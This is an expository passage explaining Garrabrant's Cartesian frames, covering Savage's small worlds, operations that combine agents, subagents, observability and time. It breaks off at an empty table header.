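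The two probabilities agree when the advantage of one prize over another doesn't depend on the event. Savage was confident that this holds for ordinary lotteries, where the numbers drawn don't affect how useful a car is. But he couldn't find a general test that avoided taking the grand world "much too seriously", and he admitted this was a reason for caution.

Garrabrant and colleagues ask what guarantees that the best act in a small world is also the best in a larger one. They cite the philosopher James Joyce, who approaches the question by refining decision problems. In *Decision Problems* (1999), Joyce keeps Savage's separation of actions, states and outcomes but treats all three as propositions, which can readily be split into more specific ones. According to *Interventionist decision theory* (2017), Joyce also argued that David Lewis's causal decision theory fails to apply to the small-world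 decisions people actually face. That paper proposes a variant of Lewis's theory that uses causal models to fix this.

Economists have also continued to work on this problem. Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, look for conditions on beliefs and preferences under which a person's limited picture is adequate for a given decision, even though their awareness is still growing. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, complains that Savage's modern followers apply his theory everywhere, despite his warnings against this.

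A frame makes the problem easy to exhibit. The driver valued the seaside road at 1 in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sun, and the highway at 5 throughout. The 1 reflects a late arrival, and every other outcome is on time. Let p keep only punctuality:

| | rainy | cloudy | sunny |
|---|---|---|---|
| **seaside** | late | on time | on time |
| **highway** | on time | on time | on time |

Here the highway is at least as good as the seaside road in every column, whatever the forecast. With the original values, the seaside road is better on average when sun is more than twice as likely as rain, because it is worth 2 more to her than the highway in sun and 4 less in rain.

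The results about control imply that a guarantee in a coarse table also holds in any more detailed table that relabels to it. For example, the highway guarantees punctuality in both. Conclusions about observation need more care. In the coarse version of the prime-number example, checking the number seems to have no downside. The same strategy is available in the detailed version, but it heats the AI. The coarse table leaves out the heat, so it can't be used to judge whether a right answer is worth it.

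Garrabrant and colleagues expect Cartesian frames to help with Savage's question about the best act, but they prove no theorem about when the best act stays the same. Savage's condition involves probabilities and values, which a frame lacks, so a modeller would have to add both before stating it. The modeller also has to supply p, which requires already having the detailed worlds, and the agent may lack the concepts to describe them. Savage doubted that anyone could write down complete rules for choosing a small world, and left the choice to judgment and experience.

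## Combining agents and finding agents within agents

Coarsening replaces the worlds in a frame and keeps the agent, but a modeller can also keep the worlds and either merge two agents into one or split one into parts. In the sports match, the agent can be the whole team or a single player, so the modeller needs these operations to relate the two frames.

One small game will do for most of the work. Player 1 picks x and player 2 picks y at the same time. Both numbers are 0 or 1, and the world is the pair xy, so 10 means that player 1 picked 1 and player 2 picked 0. Call player 1's frame P and player 2's frame Q:

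| P | y = 0 | y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **x = 0** | 00 | 01 |
| **x = 1** | 10 | 11 |

| Q | x = 0 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **y = 0** | 00 | 10 |
| **y = 1** | 01 | 11 |

Each player is the other's whole environment, so Q is the dual of P.

### Sum: either agent's options

The sum of two frames has one agent that can use any option from either frame. For C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆):

$$C \oplus D = (A \sqcup B,\ E \times F,\ \diamond), \qquad a \diamond (e,f) = a \cdot e, \quad b \diamond (e,f) = b \star f$$

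The sign ⊔ means putting all the rows of both frames in one list and keeping them apart even if their labels coincide. Each column is a pair, one column from C and one from D. For the two players, this gives four rows and four columns:

| P ⊕ Q | y = 0; x = 0 | y = 0; x = 1 | y = 1; x = 0 | y = 1; x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **sit as player 1, x = 0** | 00 | 00 | 01 | 01 |
| **sit as player 1, x = 1** | 10 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
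| **sit as player 2, y = 0** | 00 | 10 | 00 | 10 |
| **sit as player 2, y = 1** | 01 | 11 | 01 | 11 |

The agent chooses a seat and a number. The environment fills the other seat, which could be either one, so each column holds a number for each case. The agent can ensure x = 0, or it can ensure y = 0, but no row guarantees the world 00.

*Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* illustrates the sum with Rebecca, who is considering which chess opening to play. As a chess player she can only make chess moves, but as someone who wants lunch she could put her plate on the board. The sum of these two agents can choose whether to play chess at all, and its environment must be able to respond to either a chess move or a plate.

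The agent of the sum C ⊕ D is at least as strong as the agents of C and D, in the sense that both frames have morphisms to the sum. It is also the weakest such agent, because if C and D both have morphisms to a third frame, so does C ⊕ D.

### Product: ready for either game

In the product, the environment decides which game is on, and the agent needs an option for each:

$$C \,\&\, D = (A \times B,\ E \sqcup F,\ \diamond), \qquad (a,b) \diamond e = a \cdot e, \quad (a,b) \diamond f = b \star f$$

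| P & Q | seat 1, y = 0 | seat 1, y = 1 | seat 2, x = 0 | seat 2, x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **x = 0 in seat 1, y = 0 in seat 2** | 00 | 01 | 00 | 10 |
| **x = 0 in seat 1, y = 1 in seat 2** | 00 | 01 | 01 | 11 |
| **x = 1 in seat 1, y = 0 in seat 2** | 10 | 11 | 00 | 10 |
| **x = 1 in seat 1, y = 1 in seat 2** | 10 | 11 | 01 | 11 |

This is the table for the sum turned on its side, with some reordering. In general, the product is the sum as the environment sees it, so we can compute it by taking the duals of both frames, adding them and taking the dual of the result:

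$$C \,\&\, D = (C^* \oplus D^*)^*$$

The umbrella frame with the window is also the product of two frames. One describes a rainy day, with rows u and n and a single column containing ur and nr. The other describes a sunny day, with the same rows and a single column containing us and ns. The product's agent chooses what to do in rain and what to do in sun, which gives the four policies u, n, u ↔ r and u ↔ s.

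A set S is observable exactly when the frame is equivalent to a product of two frames, one with all its worlds inside S and the other with all its worlds outside. The agent then has a separate choice for each case. In P & Q, the agent can also adapt to its seat, but "I am in seat 1" is not observable because the world 00 can come about in either seat.

### Tensor: two agents as a team

Garrabrant imagines a supervisor who can take over the decisions of a mining robot and a drilling robot. In the tensor, written C ⊗ D, the supervisor controls both robots at once. Each row of the tensor is therefore a pair (a, b), with one option from each agent.

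The columns are harder to define. Once the second agent has picked b, the first agent should face some column of its own frame, so the team's environment has to supply a function h from B to E. It also has to supply a function g from A to F, which gives the second agent a column once the first has picked a. Both ways of working out the result have to lead to the same world:

$$a \cdot h(b) = b \star g(a) \quad \text{for all } a \in A,\ b \in B$$

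This is the condition for (g, h) to be a morphism from C to the dual of D. Writing hom(C, D\*) for the set of all such morphisms, the definition is:

$$C \otimes D = (A \times B,\ \text{hom}(C, D^*),\ \diamond), \qquad (a,b) \diamond (g,h) = a \cdot h(b) = b \star g(a)$$

For the two players, there are four candidates for g and four for h, so there are 16 pairs. When both players pick 0, the world a · h(b) starts with 0 because it is in player 1's row for x = 0, and the world b ⋆ g(a) ends with 0 because it is in player 2's row for y = 0. These must be the same world, so both are 00. So h must send "y = 0" to the column y = 0, and g must send "x = 0" to the column x = 0. The other combinations work the same way, so only one of the 16 pairs meets the condition. Since the dual of Q is P, this pair is the identity morphism from P to itself.

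| P ⊗ Q | identity |
|---|---|
| **x = 0, y = 0** | 00 |
| **x = 0, y = 1** | 01 |
| **x = 1, y = 0** | 10 |
| **x = 1, y = 1** | 11 |

The team can choose the world by itself. Neither player can do this alone, and neither can the agent of the sum, which must leave one player's choice to someone else.

In a larger example, Jack, Kate and Luke each vote for or against holding a party, and the worlds record who voted for it. Jack's frame has two rows for his own vote and four columns for the combinations of the other two votes. Kate's frame has the same form, with rows for her vote. There are 16 × 16 = 256 candidate pairs of functions, of which two are morphisms, one for each way Luke can vote. The tensor of Jack's and Kate's frames therefore leaves only Luke's vote to the environment, which makes it the dual of Luke's frame. This is the expected result, because Luke's environment is the team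 of Jack and Kate.

Using the tensor to add a bystander, represented by the frame 1, to a team changes nothing, just as multiplying a number by 1 changes nothing. The tensor also distributes over the sum, as multiplication does over addition. Confusingly, the operation called "product" counts as additive, because its name comes from category theory. Garrabrant took the symbols and much of the vocabulary from linear logic.

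The tensor makes sense only for agents that don't overlap. Suppose C's agent has a row that ensures S and D's agent has a row that prevents it. If the team selects both rows, the resulting world would have to be both inside and outside S. No column can give such a world, so the tensor has rows but no columns and is equivalent to ⊤. This happens whenever an agent that controls something forms a team with itself. In P ⊗ P, for example, one copy of player 1 can pick x = 0 while the other picks x = 1.

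Finding the columns may also be hard in practice. *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* reports no efficient general method for telling whether a morphism exists between two frames, and conjectures that the problem might be NP-complete. If so, it would be one of many search problems with no known fast algorithm.

### Spurious environments

The worlds in the two-player game record everything both players do. When they record less, the tensor can include columns that the modeller never intended. Recall the button that Alice and Bob can each press, with only the worlds "pressed" and "not pressed". (In Garrabrant's version, the button destroys the Earth.) Alice's frame and Bob's frame have this tensor:

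| | column 1 | column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **both press** | pressed | pressed |
| **only Alice presses** | pressed | pressed |
| **only Bob presses** | pressed | pressed |
| **neither presses** | not pressed | pressed |

In the second column, the button goes down even if neither Alice nor Bob presses it. This makes sense if a third person, Charlie, could also press it, but the column is spurious if Alice and Bob are the only people in the room. The tensor includes the column because it includes every environment compatible with the two frames, and neither frame rules out Charlie.

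The sum has the same problem. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which the worlds are Alice's payoffs. She gets 2 if both players cooperate, 1 if both defect, 3 if only she defects and 0 if only Bob does. One frame describes Alice committed to cooperating, with the single row 2, 0. Another describes her committed to defecting, with the row 3, 1. We might expect their sum to be Alice's ordinary frame, but it has two extra columns:

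| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects | Bob copies Alice | Bob does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **cooperate** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **defect** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Bob can copy Alice's move only if he sees it first, which the story rules out.

Garrabrant's remedy is to let the modeller delete columns, within limits. A sub-sum of C and D keeps some of the columns of C ⊕ D. The limit is that C's rows alone must still give a frame equivalent to C, and D's rows alone a frame equivalent to D. A sub-tensor keeps a set X of the columns of C ⊗ D, on the condition that each member's view of the team comes out right:

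$$C \simeq (A,\ B \times X), \qquad D \simeq (B,\ A \times X)$$

For the button, column 1 alone passes, and so do both columns together. Column 2 alone fails because it lacks the world "not pressed", which Alice's own frame contains. In the prisoner's dilemma, seven of the 16 subsets of columns are sub-sums, namely those in which all four payoffs appear.

One of the seven keeps only the last two columns, so Bob always reacts to Alice's move, which is further from the story than the full sum is. The conditions prevent a modeller from deleting too much, but they don't determine the right frame. The modeller still has to know whether Bob can see Alice's move or whether Charlie is in the room. Sometimes no sub-tensor exists, for instance when two agents' frames contain worlds but their tensor has no columns.

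Spurious columns often come from coarsening. Suppose the party happens if most of the three vote for it, and the worlds now record only whether it happens. Jack's frame collapses to three columns, in which the party is off whatever he does, on whatever he does, or up to him. Kate's frame collapses to the same table. The tensor of these small frames has six columns. Two belong to majority voting, one for each way Luke can vote. The other four are spurious. In one Jack decides alone, in one Kate decides alone, and in the last two Luke alone has decided, once for the party and once against it.

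All six columns would be correct under a different system, in which a coin toss decides whether the majority rules or one of the three becomes dictator. Jack's coarse frame is the same under both systems, so no operation on the coarse frames could distinguish the two systems. Forming the team before coarsening is safer. For sums and products, the order makes no difference.

### Par and internal hom

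Two more operations follow from the tensor. The first is par, written ⅋, which applies the tensor to the environments:

$$C \,⅋\, D = (C^* \otimes D^*)^*$$

In the two-player game, each player's environment is the other player, so par puts both players in the environment and leaves an agent with only one option. The resulting frame has one row and four columns. If anything is settled outside both agents, the resulting frame has no rows. Garrabrant included par for completeness and didn't expect to use it much.

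The internal hom, C ⊸ D, has the morphisms from C to D as its rows and A × F as its columns. Garrabrant describes it as D with a C-shaped hole in it, like a football team with one player missing. The environment supplies the missing player's choice as well as everything the whole team would face. If T is the team P ⊗ Q, there are two morphisms from P to T, one for each value of y, and P ⊸ T gives player 2's frame, so removing player 1 from the team leaves player 2.

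### What makes one agent part of another

Garrabrant and colleagues call an agent a subagent of a larger agent if its choices, together with other factors, determine which option the larger agent takes. In their example, a corporation's subagents include its sales and finance departments. An assistant who works in sales could be a subagent of that department, and of the whole corporation too, without being a subagent of finance. They also count an agent that has made a commitment as a subagent of the agent it was before.

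The covering definition is the easiest to check. C is a subagent of D, written C ◃ D, if for every column e of C there is a morphism (g, h) from C to D and a column f of D with

$$h(f) = e$$

In other words, for every environment C's agent may be in, there is a way to fit that agent into D's game that matches that environment. For example, player 1 is a subagent of the team T. The team has only one column, so each morphism from P to T can cover only one column of P. One morphism covers y = 0 by sending x = 0 to the team option 00 and x = 1 to 10. Another covers y = 1 by sending them to 01 and 11. Each morphism represents something player 2 might do.

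The currying definition makes the larger agent's decision into a game of its own. Let Z be a frame whose "worlds" are the options of D's agent. Its rows M are the member's options, its columns N are the other influences on what D's agent does, and each cell holds the option that D's agent ends up taking. For player 1 and the team, Z is:

| Z | y = 0 | y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **x = 0** | team plays 00 | team plays 01 |
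| **x = 1** | team plays 10 | team plays 11 |

Looking up a team option in Z and then using it as a row of D gives a frame over the original worlds. This is the construction that put detail back into coarse worlds, with D's options in place of the coarse worlds:

$$D^\circ(Z) = (M,\ N \times F,\ \diamond), \qquad m \diamond (n, f) = (m \bullet n) \star f$$

Here • is the evaluation function of Z. The member's environment now includes both the rest of the team and the team's own environment. C is a subagent of D if C is equivalent to D°(Z) for some Z.

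Why do the definitions agree? Suppose the covering definition holds. Build Z by taking C's options as its rows and every morphism (g, h) from C to D as a column, with g(a) in the cell for row a. A column of D°(Z) is then a morphism paired with a column f of D, and its entry in row a is

$$g(a) \star f = a \cdot h(f)$$

So this column is a copy of column h(f) of C. Every column of C appears this way, because the morphisms cover all of them. D°(Z) therefore has the same rows as C and, apart from repeats, the same columns, so the two frames are equivalent.

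In the other direction, we start with D°(Z). Each column n of Z gives a morphism from D°(Z) to D that sends row m to the option m • n and sends column f of D back to the column (n, f) of D°(Z). Together these morphisms cover every column of D°(Z). If C is only equivalent to D°(Z), we can adjust a morphism to hit any given column of C by swapping that column in for its duplicate, which never changes a world.

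Another definition of subagent uses only morphisms. Each column of C corresponds to exactly one morphism from C to ⊥, the frame whose agent can choose any world. C is a subagent of D if each of these morphisms can be written as a morphism from C to D followed by one from D to ⊥.

In one remark, Garrabrant and colleagues equate the covering definition with the existence of a single morphism whose h reaches every column of C. That condition is stricter, and the two-player game is a counterexample. The team T has one column and P has two, so a single morphism from P to T can reach only one of P's columns. The definition itself and the proofs are unaffected because they allow a different morphism for each column. A reader of Garrabrant's posts had pointed out that category theory has a standard notion of a sub-object, which requires one morphism to cover every column. That notion would handle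 commitments but would exclude player 1.

Every agent is a subagent of itself, and a subagent of a subagent of D is a subagent of D, so the assistant in the sales department belongs to the corporation. But two different agents can be subagents of each other. Suppose Alice can choose cake, choose pie or let Bob decide:

| | Bob would pick cake | Bob would pick pie |
|---|---|---|
| **cake** | cake | cake |
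| **pie** | pie | pie |
| **let Bob decide** | cake | pie |

Alice is a subagent of the team of Alice and Bob, which chooses between cake and pie. If Alice commits to making up her own mind, the third row of her table is removed and the two columns become duplicates. Merging them leaves a choice between cake and pie, which is the team's frame. So the team is also a subagent of Alice, although her original frame has no duplicates and isn't equivalent to the team's. A subagent therefore need not be smaller or weaker than the agent it is a subagent of.

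The definition is also broad in extreme cases. Every agent, including the seat-chooser in P ⊕ Q, is a subagent of the all-powerful agent. The agent of ⊤, which has an option but no environment, is a subagent of every agent because ⊤ has no columns to cover.

### Commitments and team members

An additive subagent faces the same environment as the larger agent but has fewer options. The driver who rules out one of her roads is an example. Formally, C is an additive subagent of D if, up to equivalence, both frames have the same columns and C's rows are some of D's:

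$$C \simeq (A', E), \qquad D \simeq (A, E), \qquad A' \subseteq A$$

A multiplicative subagent is one member of a team. The team's options are pairs (m, n), and the member controls only m:

$$C \simeq (M,\ N \times E), \qquad D \simeq (M \times N,\ E)$$

Both frames use the same function of m, n and e to determine the world. They differ only in that n belongs to the rows in the team's frame and to the columns in the member's frame.

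If the team T promises that x will be 0, its table shrinks to the rows 00 and 01 with one column, so the promise creates an additive subagent. Player 1 is a multiplicative subagent of T, but not an additive one, because a commitment by T leaves a single column and player 1's frame P has two different columns. A member's frame always contains the same worlds as the team's, since the other player's choice only moves from the rows to the columns. The promise makes 10 and 11 impossible, so it does not create a multiplicative subagent. Player 1's options are coarser than the team's, because picking x = 0 only narrows the outcome to 00 or 01, and player 2 decides between them.

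Under the currying definition, Z has a single column for an additive subagent, because the subagent's choice alone determines the larger agent's option. For a multiplicative subagent, every option of the larger agent appears somewhere in Z.

A frame C is an additive subagent of a frame D if D is equivalent to a sub-sum of C and some other frame, and a multiplicative subagent if D is equivalent to a sub-tensor of C and some other frame. Garrabrant calls the other frame C's "brother" in a sub-sum and its "sister" in a sub-tensor. For example, the brother of someone who has promised to carry an umbrella is the version of that person who promised not to. The sister of a football player is the rest of the team.

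The formula for multiplicative subagents stays true if we take both duals and swap the roles of M and E. So if player 1 is a member of the team, the team's environment is a member of player 1's environment. Additive subagents have no similar property.

### The decomposition theorem

Commitment and membership account for every subagent. The decomposition theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues prove is that C₀ is a subagent of C₁ if and only if there is a frame C₂ with

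$$C_0 \triangleleft_\times C_2 \triangleleft_+ C_1$$

The subscripts × and + stand for multiplicative and additive. The larger agent first commits to a smaller set of options, and C₀'s agent is then one member of the committed team.

The proof constructs C₂ from the currying definition. If C₀ is a subagent of C₁, there is a frame Z over C₁'s options with C₀ equivalent to C₁°(Z). Deleting from C₁ the rows for any options that do not appear in Z gives C₂, which is an additive subagent of C₁ because it has the same columns and a subset of the rows. C₁°(Z) does not use the deleted rows, so C₂°(Z) is the same table, and C₀ is equivalent to it. Every option of C₂ appears in Z, so C₀ is a multiplicative subagent of C₂. The converse holds because additive and multiplicative subagents are both subagents, and a subagent of a subagent is a subagent.

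Garrabrant illustrates the theorem with children deciding between baseball and football. The group that has chosen baseball is an additive subagent of the undecided group, and Alice, one of the players, is a multiplicative subagent of the baseball team.

The theorem also covers cases where an agent joins a team before making a commitment. Suppose player 1 joins the team and then promises to pick x = 0. This leaves one row, 00 and 01, whose outcome depends on player 2. The theorem gets the same frame by putting the commitment first. The whole team commits to 00 or 01, and player 1 is then a member with nothing left to decide.

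Garrabrant makes the philosophical claim that team membership and commitment are best seen as one concept, and supports it partly by noting that the general definition is simple. Simplicity alone is weak evidence, particularly for a definition that also admits the agent of ⊤. The theorem is better support because it shows that the general definition covers only the two familiar relationships and their combination. Whether the two deserve one name is still a matter of taste. An old promise and membership of a football team restrict a person's freedom in different ways, though Cartesian frames describe both restrictions in terms of rows and columns.

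Treating a group as an agent is attractive partly because a modeller who adds preferences to the frames can then judge the group by the same standard of rationality as its members.

### Four operations

Garrabrant and colleagues turn these relationships into procedures that start with a frame and produce a new one.

| Operation | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Committing | Choose some rows and delete the rest | An additive subagent |
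| Assuming | Choose some columns and delete the rest | The same agent in a more limited environment |
| Externalizing | Split the agent's choice in two and move one part into the columns | A multiplicative subagent |
| Internalizing | Split the environment's choice in two and move one part into the rows | A larger agent that has the old one as a member |

Committing and assuming are duals, since an assumption is a commitment made on the environment's behalf. In an example from *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames*, a student had three options yesterday: study for a test, ignore it, or plan to copy someone's answers. Copying guarantees an A+, ignoring the test gives her a C+, and studying gives her a grade that depends on whether she oversleeps and how demanding her teacher is. She decided not to copy, and this commitment leaves only the other two options in today's frame. If she now learns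 that the teacher is demanding, she can assume this by deleting the column for a typical teacher.

There is a morphism from today's frame to yesterday's, and another from today's frame to the one with the better-informed student, but there is none in either direction between yesterday's frame and the better-informed student's. An agent can be stronger by having more options or by having fewer environments to deal with, and morphisms give no way to weigh one against the other.

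Externalizing takes more work. Start by sorting the agent's options A into blocks, and let K be the set of blocks. One part of the agent picks a block. The other part has an answer ready for every block, in the form of a function s that selects one option from each. Write A/K for the set of all such functions. Either part can be the new agent:

$$\text{picks the block:} \quad (K,\ A/K \times E), \qquad k \diamond (s, e) = s(k) \cdot e$$

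$$\text{answers it:} \quad (A/K,\ K \times E), \qquad s \star (k, e) = s(k) \cdot e$$

Take the team T, which has the four options 00, 01, 10 and 11 and a single column. Sort them by x into the blocks {00, 01} and {10, 11}. There are 2 × 2 = 4 ways to select one option from each block, and they amount to four rules for choosing y. The part that picks the block has two rows and four columns:

| | y = 0 | y = x | y = 1 − x | y = 1 |
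|---|---|---|---|---|
| **block x = 0** | 00 | 00 | 01 | 01 |
| **block x = 1** | 10 | 11 | 10 | 11 |

The part that answers it has four rows and two columns:

| | block x = 0 | block x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **y = 0** | 00 | 10 |
| **y = x** | 00 | 11 |
| **y = 1 − x** | 01 | 10 |
| **y = 1** | 01 | 11 |

These frames differ from those of the original players because Player 2 picked y without seeing x, while the part that answers can copy x or do the opposite, as the person at the window can match the umbrella to the rain. Externalizing always splits an agent into one part that goes first and another that responds. To get back to simultaneous moves, we can assume that the answer ignores x, which deletes the two middle columns of the first table and leaves P. Committing the responding part to ignoring x deletes the two middle rows of the second table and leaves Q.

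One team can therefore have several pairs of members, and we can't tell from its frame how they divide the work. The tensor of the two new parts has 2 × 4 = 8 rows and one column. Each world appears twice, because half of every answering rule goes unused once the block is known. Merging the duplicates gives the same four rows of T that the tensor of P and Q gave.

The number of answering rules is the product of the block sizes, so it grows quickly. For example, twelve options in three blocks of four give 4³ = 64 rules.

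Internalizing applies the same procedure to the columns. If we put each column of P in its own block, there is only one way to select a column from each block, so the environment has nothing left to decide. The agent now picks a block as well as a row, which means choosing both y and x, and the result is T. If we put both columns in a single block, the agent has only one block to pick, so P doesn't change. Repeating any of the four operations with the same choice changes nothing, since that choice has already moved across the boundary.

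### Assuming there is no meteor

In the umbrella frame with the window and the meteor, the agent controls nothing, because every row contains the world m:

| | r | s | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| **u** | ur | us | m |
| **n** | nr | ns | m |
| **u ↔ r** | ur | ns | m |
| **u ↔ s** | nr | us | m |

Assuming that there is no meteor means deleting column m, which leaves columns r and s. Row u then contains only ur and us, while row n contains only nr and ns. The agent can ensure {ur, us} with u and prevent it with n, so it controls whether it has an umbrella. It also regains control of whether the umbrella matches the rain, using the other two rows. The number of controllable sets rises from zero to eight, made up of the four from the frame with the window, each with or without m. The world m is still in W but no longer appears in the table.

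No commitment by the agent could achieve this. Committing deletes rows, and m would still be in every row that was left.

A product adds the meteor back to the frame with the window. The second frame in the product has one row and one column, and its only world is m. The product's agent needs a policy for rain and sun and an option for the meteor, and there is only one option for the meteor. The product therefore has four rows and three columns, and its table is the one above.

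Together, the two operations give another test for observability. Assuming that S holds keeps only the columns of the original frame that lie inside S, and assuming that S fails keeps only those that lie outside it. S is observable exactly when the product of the two resulting frames is equivalent to the original frame. The meteor passes this test, but rain in the blind frame does not. Assuming rain leaves a choice between ur and nr, and assuming sun leaves a choice between us and ns, so the product has four rows, while the blind frame has two. The missing rows are u ↔ r and u ↔ s, the policies that would require seeing the weather.

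## Recovering the order of events

A Cartesian frame does not record time or list moves, so any fact about the order of events has to be inferred from the pattern of worlds in the cells. In the umbrella tables, only the rows u ↔ r and u ↔ s show that a person sees the weather before choosing.

Game theorists have two standard ways to describe a game. The extensive form is a tree that shows who moves when and what they know at that point. The normal form is a matrix with a row for each of one player's policies and a column for each of the other's. Turning a tree into a matrix is routine. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant wants to do the reverse and asks when the timing and information in the tree can be worked out from the unlabeled matrix alone.

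Take the ultimatum game, and let each world record the offer and the answer. The world 6a means that the proposer offered 6 and the responder accepted, and 3r means that the proposer offered 3 and the responder refused. With the responder as the agent, the frame is:

| | offer 6 | offer 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **accept either** | 6a | 3a |
| **accept only 6** | 6a | 3r |
| **accept only 3** | 6r | 3a |
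| **reject both** | 6r | 3r |

This is the umbrella frame with the window, relabelled, so the responder observes the offer. In the dual, where the proposer is the agent, the column "accept only 6" contains both an acceptance (6a) and a refusal (3r), so the proposer can't observe the answer. The responder can condition on the proposer's choice, but not the other way round, which is good evidence that the offer came first.

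The order of events can be recovered only if the worlds are detailed enough to record the moves. If the worlds are just payoffs, both refusals become the world "0, 0", which appears in both of the responder's columns. Any set that avoids splitting a column must then contain all three payoff pairs or none of them, so the responder observes nothing of interest.

### Two rounds

Suppose an agent sees a bit (0 or 1), acts by choosing 0 or 1, sees a second bit and acts again. A world is the four digits in order, so there are 2⁴ = 16 worlds. The second bit the agent sees may depend on its first act.

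A full policy needs a first act for each value of the first bit, which gives 2² = 4 possibilities. It also needs a second act for each of the eight combinations of first bit, first act and second bit, which gives 2⁸ = 256. That makes 4 × 256 = 1,024 policies, but most are duplicates. If a policy answers a first bit of 0 with the act 0, its instructions for histories that begin 01 are never used. For each first bit, only the first act and the reply to each second bit matter, which gives 2 × 2² = 8 possibilities. With two values of the first bit, the collapsed frame has 8 × 8 = 64 rows.

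Eight columns remain after duplicates are merged. Each one fixes the first bit and one of four rules for the second bit: always 0, always 1, the same as the first act, or the opposite of the first act.

Fixing the first bit leaves an example that Garrabrant uses in the last of his twelve posts, *Time in Cartesian Frames* (2020). Yosef and Zoe are writing a three-digit binary number. Yosef picks the first digit, Zoe the second and Yosef the third. Yosef's frame is:

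| Yosef's first digit, then third | Zoe picks 0 | Zoe picks 1 | Zoe copies | Zoe does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0, then 0** | 000 | 010 | 000 | 010 |
| **0, then 1** | 001 | 011 | 001 | 011 |
| **0, then copy Zoe** | 000 | 011 | 000 | 011 |
| **0, then opposite of Zoe** | 001 | 010 | 001 | 010 |
| **1, then 0** | 100 | 110 | 110 | 100 |
| **1, then 1** | 101 | 111 | 111 | 101 |
| **1, then copy Zoe** | 100 | 111 | 111 | 100 |
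| **1, then opposite of Zoe** | 101 | 110 | 110 | 101 |

The two-round frame is the product of two copies of this table, one with a 0 in front of every world and one with a 1. The agent chooses a row for each copy and the environment chooses which copy applies, so the first bit is observable.

The second bit is not observable. If a set of worlds is observable, each column lies entirely inside or entirely outside it. In Yosef's table, the last two columns each contain worlds with both values of Zoe's digit, because Yosef's first choice affects that digit. The same happens in four of the eight columns of the two-round frame.

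Deleting those columns wouldn't make the second bit observable either. The agent would need a row in which the first act always equals the second bit, but no row makes the first act depend on a bit that comes later.

Still, the agent uses the second bit when it chooses its second act. The test for observability does not detect this because it applies to the agent's whole policy at once. A better test would apply to the part of the agent that has yet to act, and Garrabrant constructs one from operations on frames.

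### Eight definitions of observability

Garrabrant gives eight definitions of what it means for an agent to observe a finite partition V of the worlds, such as rainy and sunny worlds, and proves that they are equivalent. An agent observes the partition if it observes every piece.

The first definition applies the original test to each piece. The second requires that, for every way of assigning one of the agent's rows to each piece of V, some row carries out that assignment. In the window example, there are four rows and two kinds of weather, so there are 4² = 16 assignments, and for each assignment, one of the four rows carries it out.

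The remaining definitions split the frame into parts and recombine them in one of three ways. Each way gives two definitions, one that requires only that a suitable set of parts exists and one that specifies the parts. One of these ways is the product, described earlier, in which the parts come from assuming each piece of V in turn.

Another method uses internalizing and externalizing. For an agent with at least one option, the partition V is observable exactly when

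$$C \simeq \text{External}_V(\text{Internal}_V(C))$$

Internalizing the weather in the frame with the window gives an agent that can choose any of the four worlds. Externalizing the weather then removes the agent's choice of weather but leaves it with a response to each kind, which gives the four policies we started with. If we start from the blind frame, internalizing gives the same agent, and externalizing then gives the frame with the window. We don't recover the blind frame, so the blind agent does not observe the weather.

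The remaining method uses the tensor, and its proof needed repairs. A reader found that the definition fails for the null frame, so the definition needs an exception for agents with no options. One step in the proof also works only after removing duplicate rows and columns. Neither problem affects ordinary frames.

### Updating, or choosing a policy in advance

The product and the tensor give different pictures of someone looking out of the window. In the product, there are two people, one promised that it is raining and the other that it is sunny, and each decides whether to take an umbrella. Garrabrant calls this view "updateful", because someone who sees rain treats the sunny worlds as though they did not exist.

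The tensor divides the person into two teammates, one for each kind of weather. Here is the rainy-day teammate:

| | rain | sun, with umbrella | sun, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| **u** | ur | us | ns |
| **n** | nr | us | ns |

The sunny worlds are still in the table, but this teammate can't affect them. In general, an agent is powerless outside a set S if, whenever one row gives a world outside S in some column, every other row gives the same world in that column. The multiplicative definition requires C to be equivalent to a tensor of such agents:

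$$C \simeq C_1 \otimes \dots \otimes C_n, \qquad C_i \text{ powerless outside } S_i$$

where S₁ to Sₙ are the pieces of V. The sunny-day teammate has the same table with the weather reversed. Together they have 2 × 2 = 4 rows. If it rains, the rainy-day teammate decides about the umbrella, and the other one's choice makes no difference. If it is sunny, the roles switch. The team's frame is therefore the frame with the window.

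In this "updateless" view, the person chooses a complete policy, and the weather determines which part of it has an effect. The rainy-day teammate is a multiplicative subagent of the person, whereas the person with a promise of rain is the original agent in a more limited environment.

When an agent really observes the partition, the two views agree. Garrabrant prefers the tensor, even though it is more complicated, because he thinks it handles approximate observation better. If the person at the window occasionally mistakes sun for rain, the rainy-day teammate has a little influence over sunny worlds, and its table can represent that influence. The table for someone promised rain can't, because it includes no sunny worlds.

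I would not lean hard on this

 argument, though, since a frame has no probabilities and so no way to call an influence small.

### A frame for each moment

*Time in Cartesian Frames* uses externalizing to separate the choices an agent has already made from those it has yet to make. The construction has four steps.

1. Represent a moment as a partition T of the worlds. Two worlds belong to the same piece if their histories agree up to that moment. Just after Yosef's first choice, the pieces are the numbers that begin with 0 and the numbers that begin with 1.
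2. Sort the agent's rows into blocks according to what they have done by then. Two rows share a block if, in every column, their worlds fall in the same piece of T. Yosef's eight rows form two blocks of four.
3. Externalize the choice of block. The environment now picks the block, and the remaining agent has one row ready from each.
4. Test for observability in the new frame. Garrabrant calls a partition V observable after time T if the new frame's agent observes V.

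The later Yosef has 4 × 4 = 16 rows. Pairing the two blocks with Zoe's four columns gives 2 × 4 = 8 columns, which merge into four, one for each pair of first and second digits. His rows contain every rule for choosing the third digit from the first two, so he observes Zoe's digit.

Yosef now has twice as many rows as before, even though he makes one fewer choice. The earlier Yosef could also make his third digit depend on his first, but he chose the first digit himself, so many of those policies were duplicates.

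In the two-round game, the blocks are the four rules for choosing the first act from the first bit, with 16 rows in each. Externalizing gives 16⁴ = 65,536 rows and 4 × 8 = 32 columns, which merge into 16. The frames for the whole game are:

| Moment | Rows | Columns | Bits and acts observed | Acts controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
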